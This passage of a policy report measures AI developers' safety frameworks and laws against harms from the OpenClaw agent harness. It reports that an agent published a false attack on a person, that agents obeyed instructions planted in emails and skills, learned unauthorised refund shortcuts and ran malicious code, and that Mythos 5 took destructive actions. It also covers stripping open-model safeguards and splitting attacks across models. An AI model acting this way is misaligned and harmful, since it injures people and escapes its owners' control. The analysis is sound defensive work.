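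Version 3.0 has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second covers help for expert teams seeking new weapons that could do far more harm than COVID-19. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that could greatly accelerate research in sensitive fields. For AI research, Anthropic's working definition is the ability to compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

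This list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic defines the relevant risks as those of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a cybersecurity category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model can qualify as "Critical" is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development. The framework is for severe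 harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Other developers' frameworks have the same emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, finds that they tend to concentrate on a few kinds of risk and give less attention to others, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. It also finds that outsiders do little to check whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because no standard audits exist. A developer could therefore have considered OpenClaw internally without outsiders being able to know.

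### Four harms set against the thresholds

The table shows what each of four harms from OpenClaw's record would trigger by itself under the two policies. A model involved in one of these cases could still have crossed a threshold in other tests.

| Harm | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway open to strangers | None | None | The intruder uses permissions the owner has already granted and needs no dangerous ability in the model |
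| A malicious skill that steals keys | None | None; High in cyber only if the model itself can automate serious attacks | Human authors supplied the harmful code or instructions |
| An instruction planted in an email | None, unless it leads to weapons help or catastrophic sabotage | None, unless the hijacked model has High cyber abilities | The model fails to resist a trick, which is a weakness and not an ability |
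| An agent that publishes an attack on a person | None | None | The harm falls on one person, and OpenAI's framework does not track persuasion |

Open gateways are the clearest case of a problem that retesting the model would not have detected. They had no password, so a stranger who reached one could run commands however good or poor the connected model was.

A malicious skill involves the model more, because the agent reads the skill and may run its code. But the ClawHavoc skills still relied on ordinary theft from an unencrypted file. OpenAI would have to treat a model as High if it could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks, but not merely because it would install a malicious skill.

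Prompt injection fits the thresholds badly for a different reason. As models get better at many dangerous tasks, they may also get better at resisting planted instructions. A new model could therefore be safer than its predecessor when reading a user's email, but more dangerous when a skilled attacker uses it.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to describing an OpenClaw agent, since it refers to "extensive access to sensitive assets" and independent action. It also covers systems that someone deliberately or inadvertently directs towards sabotage, which could include a hijacked agent. But the sabotage has to irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside large AI companies, where a system might interfere with the training or testing of its successors. An employee who gave OpenClaw access to a company's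 training or testing systems would bring it much closer to the threshold than someone who used it for personal errands, but no known incident involved such access.

The attack on Shambaugh meets neither policy's thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, covered harmful manipulation, but only for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm at scale. One false blog post is well below that threshold, however damaging it is to the person it names.

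The harms look larger when added together. Scans had found about 30,000 reachable gateways by late winter. To cause $100 billion of damage, the low end of "hundreds of billions", an attacker would have needed to do an average of about $3.3 million of damage through each one:

$100 billion / 30,000 = $3.3 million

That is implausible for home computers and small servers, though a few machines inside large companies could account for much of the total. It also assumes an attacker could break into all of them, which nobody has shown.

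Security specialists treated the problems as mostly familiar. On 9 February, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, published an investigation of OpenClaw. MITRE identified seven new techniques specific to the program, including instructions smuggled in through web search results, messages and skills, but found that people had already demonstrated or used all of them elsewhere. MITRE's catalogue is for defending systems against attackers and has no criteria for deciding when a model has become too capable to release.

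### Whether the frameworks leave a gap

Critics can still argue that the frameworks assess the wrong thing, since a developer assesses its model, while the damage came from permissions, skills, stored memory and contact with other agents. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists four properties of agents like OpenClaw: they read untrusted material, continue tasks by themselves, accept extensions, and often have access to files and credentials. It argues that each property is manageable alone but that the combination is unstable.

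Experiments support the idea that testing the model alone is not enough. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 sandboxed tasks covering six stages of an agent's life cycle, from setting it up and adding skills to recovering after an incident. Models' safety rankings could change substantially from one harness to another, and agents that were good at finishing tasks sometimes finished them unsafely. Wang and colleagues had likewise concluded from their 205 attacks that neither the model nor the harness alone determines an agent's security.

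*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also found many more violations in groups of agents than in agents working alone, mostly in how the agents shared information and used resources. The paper concludes that a model's ability shapes how it carries out a task, while the harness limits how safely anyone can deploy the model.

A short test can also miss the effects of memory. In a separate experiment, Shanghai AI Laboratory gave models a store of earlier actions that had earned good feedback, then tested them on new cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In the customer service cases, another AI model judged none of GPT-5.2's responses unsafe without the stored examples, and all of them unsafe with the examples. The agents had learned shortcuts, such as offering refunds that nobody had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses either way. The team used only 40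 cases across the four fields and a harness other than OpenClaw, so the exact rates mean little. But an OpenClaw agent also keeps its memory from day to day, and the experiment suggests that a model's behaviour on the first day may be a poor guide to its behaviour after a month.

The developers can reasonably leave incidents such as a deleted inbox out of their safety frameworks on grounds of severity, because the frameworks are meant to prevent mass deaths. If every leaked password triggered a review, the people responsible would have less time for the dangers that only they can assess. Anthropic says openly that it wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risks.

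Developers can also say that users chose the permissions. Singapore's IMDA assumes as much in its guidance, which tells users to put access controls around OpenClaw themselves, for instance by restricting who can post in its chat channel or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Holding users responsible is fair if they deliberately turned off a protection, but less fair if they accepted the defaults, which left the sandbox off. It also does not help people like Shambaugh, who never used the program.

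Responsibility therefore depends on the harm. OpenClaw's maintainers were best placed to stop a gateway from opening to the internet without a password, and they eventually did so in version 2.0. They also ran the marketplace that hosted the malicious skills. The model developer had more influence over whether an agent followed planted instructions or wrote a personal attack. The agent that attacked Shambaugh also had an operator who could have stopped it. None of these parties could have prevented all four harms, but the model developer could have reduced the last two without controlling the harness.

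The argument for a gap is strongest where a harness might make a model more capable than the developer's own tests indicated. If OpenClaw's memory and long unattended runs let a model complete a cyberattack that it could not complete in testing, the developer would have underestimated the model, and the framework would be directly relevant. No one has published evidence that this has happened. Developers already give models tools in these tests, and a harness built for hacking is more likely to bring out a model's full ability than one built for managing calendars.

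No developer is so far known to have broken its safety framework by leaving OpenClaw out, and these frameworks did not promise to prevent most of what went wrong. It is fairer to criticize the documents that do cover ordinary harm, such as usage policies and the general safety sections of system cards, because they set no threshold at which widespread use in a third-party harness requires a new test.

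### Safeguards that go with the model

A safety framework can protect OpenClaw users even if nobody applied it with OpenClaw in mind. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card, published on 5 February. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. These safeguards build on the ones used for GPT-5.3-Codex in ChatGPT and the API.

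Some of these safeguards are in the model itself, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Others are on the developer's servers, where automated filters can examine inputs and outputs. An OpenClaw user who calls the model through the API can't turn off either kind by changing a setting on a laptop. If a malicious skill made the agent ask the model for help attacking a company, the safeguards could block the request whether it came from OpenClaw or from OpenAI's own software.

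This answers only part of the criticism. Safeguards for High cyber ability are meant to stop people from using the model for serious attacks, not to stop an agent from deleting its owner's email. They also check only what the model receives, which may be a small part of the task. Someone could split a cyberattack between several companies' models so that each request looks harmless.

Trained behaviour also depends on what the harness puts in the context. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested this by letting agents find and use code from GitHub that contained hidden malicious parts. The models went ahead in 82% to 95% of 371 cases. The researchers then added a reminder that downloaded code might be unsafe and ran the test again. For five of the models, the share of cases in which the attack succeeded changed as follows:

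| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.0% | 89.2% |

The test did not use OpenClaw, but the danger it examined resembles that of installing a skill from a stranger. The results suggest that some developers had trained their models so that a few sentences from a harness could make them more cautious, while others had not. The first three models in the table came from companies that run them on their own servers, and the last two have open weights. Not every model fits this pattern: ByteDance's proprietary Doubao fell only from 88% to 83%.

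### Open-weight models

OpenClaw works with models that users can download and run themselves, and the developers' reply is much weaker for these models. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see how people use the model, close their accounts or run a filter on its own servers, so the only safeguards left are those it built into the model.

Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that the model itself can generate those examples. Researchers have also reversed leading methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who don't know how to do this themselves.

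A more durable method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Models trained this way are much harder to alter for harmful purposes and do no worse on unrelated tasks. But they can still use dangerous information if someone gives it to them later. A harness such as OpenClaw lets a model search the web and open files, so a model with no knowledge of an attack could find instructions online and follow them.

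Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a developer should set lower thresholds for an open-weight model and test what an attacker could turn it into, not only how it behaves on release. They divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model openly if even an altered version would pose acceptable risk. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and withhold a red-zone model until it has reassessed the model. They say Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations.

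Their approach would still miss much of OpenClaw's record. A small open model that can be tricked by a planted email could be in the green zone because it cannot cause severe harm. They also leave out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right, but that comparison does not settle how an unattended agent should ask for permission.

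The difference between open and closed models is smaller when a user pays the original developer to run an open model. Moonshot, for example, can monitor calls to Kimi on its own servers. But the user can switch to another company that runs the same weights, or run a copy at home. Running the largest open models at home is unrealistic for most people because it requires expensive computers, but switching to another host is easier.

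### What a developer can do about someone else's harness

Training reaches the most users, because the model keeps its trained behaviour in every harness. A developer can train a model to distrust instructions in emails and to ask before deleting things, but this training takes time and its results are never certain. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal processing showed signs that the model recognised these actions as wrong.

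Monitoring can work sooner. A developer can scan API calls for stolen credentials, known malicious skills or the same planted instruction reaching many accounts. But requests that appear to come from a paying customer may come from someone who stole the customer's key. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief can use an OpenClaw user's key in the same way.

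As a third method, a developer could use its terms of service to require that agents with access to private accounts run in a sandbox, or to refuse versions with a known serious flaw. It would have trouble checking the sandbox remotely, but it could have the harness report its version and settings. Anthropic and Google used their terms to limit subscription logins but set no comparable safety conditions.

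Suspending accounts is the fastest way to act against a dangerous agent, but it punishes victims as well as attackers. The owner of a hijacked agent may lose access to the model just when they need it to repair the damage. Google's suspensions in February also showed how easily automatic enforcement can affect paying customers who didn't know they had broken a rule.

OpenAI took another approach by supplying part of the harness. According to OpenClaw, users who run OpenAI's models through Codex also get Codex's controls, including Guardian, which reviews individual actions before the agent carries them out. The other developers could offer similar components.

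Warnings take less effort than any of these measures, but no developer is known to have used its API records to warn customers about a dangerous version of OpenClaw.

### How OpenAI used its framework for Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a developer applying its safety framework. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it formally placed the model at the Critical level. When the release began, it restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

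OpenAI could do this because the model was still on OpenAI's own machines and the framework already covered this kind of danger. Neither condition applied to most of the harm from OpenClaw.

Anthropic also applied its framework in response to the behaviour of agents in 2026, though not to OpenClaw. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it had discussed in its August Risk Report. A developer can therefore change a framework assessment because of what agents did, without waiting for a model to pass a new capability test. Because these agents were under evaluation, their records were much easier to study than the deleted machines of an anonymous OpenClaw operator.

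### Legal duties

Voluntary frameworks have since become part of the law, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy doesn't cover all of its obligations.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, just before OpenClaw became famous. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. A developer also has to report certain serious incidents to the state. The law does not require a harness maker such as Steinberger to do either, unless he also trains a model with an enormous amount of computing power.

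Its definition of catastrophic risk is broader than those in the companies' policies. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, if the model contributed in one of several ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. An unattended OpenClaw agent could fit that description. An attacker using the same 30,000 gateways would reach the financial threshold by causing an average of about $33,000 in damage at each, a hundredth of the amount in the earlier calculation.

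The law also covers models combined with other software, but excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It would probably exclude harm done by a stranger who uses an open gateway to run commands directly, because the model plays little part. A model that reads a planted instruction and empties a bank account has contributed materially, even though someone else wrote the harness. In principle, a developer may therefore have to consider third-party harnesses, but only for harm on a scale that OpenClaw is not known to have caused.

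Enforcement was uncertain from the start. In February, Fortune reported that OpenAI was disputing a watchdog's claim that it had violated the law. New York's act does not take effect until January 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to naming the features that made OpenClaw dangerous. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers assessing these risks must consider a model's access to tools, its interactions with other AI systems and the amount of human oversight. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

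A widely used third-party harness is therefore relevant to an assessment under the code, even if the developer has no contract with its maker. But the code concerns large-scale risks to society, so it does not clearly require a developer to prevent a single false accusation or a lost inbox. The AI Act places few duties on the other parties in those cases. It exempts most free, open-source systems unless they fall into certain regulated categories, and it does not treat a person who runs an agent for purely private purposes as a deployer.
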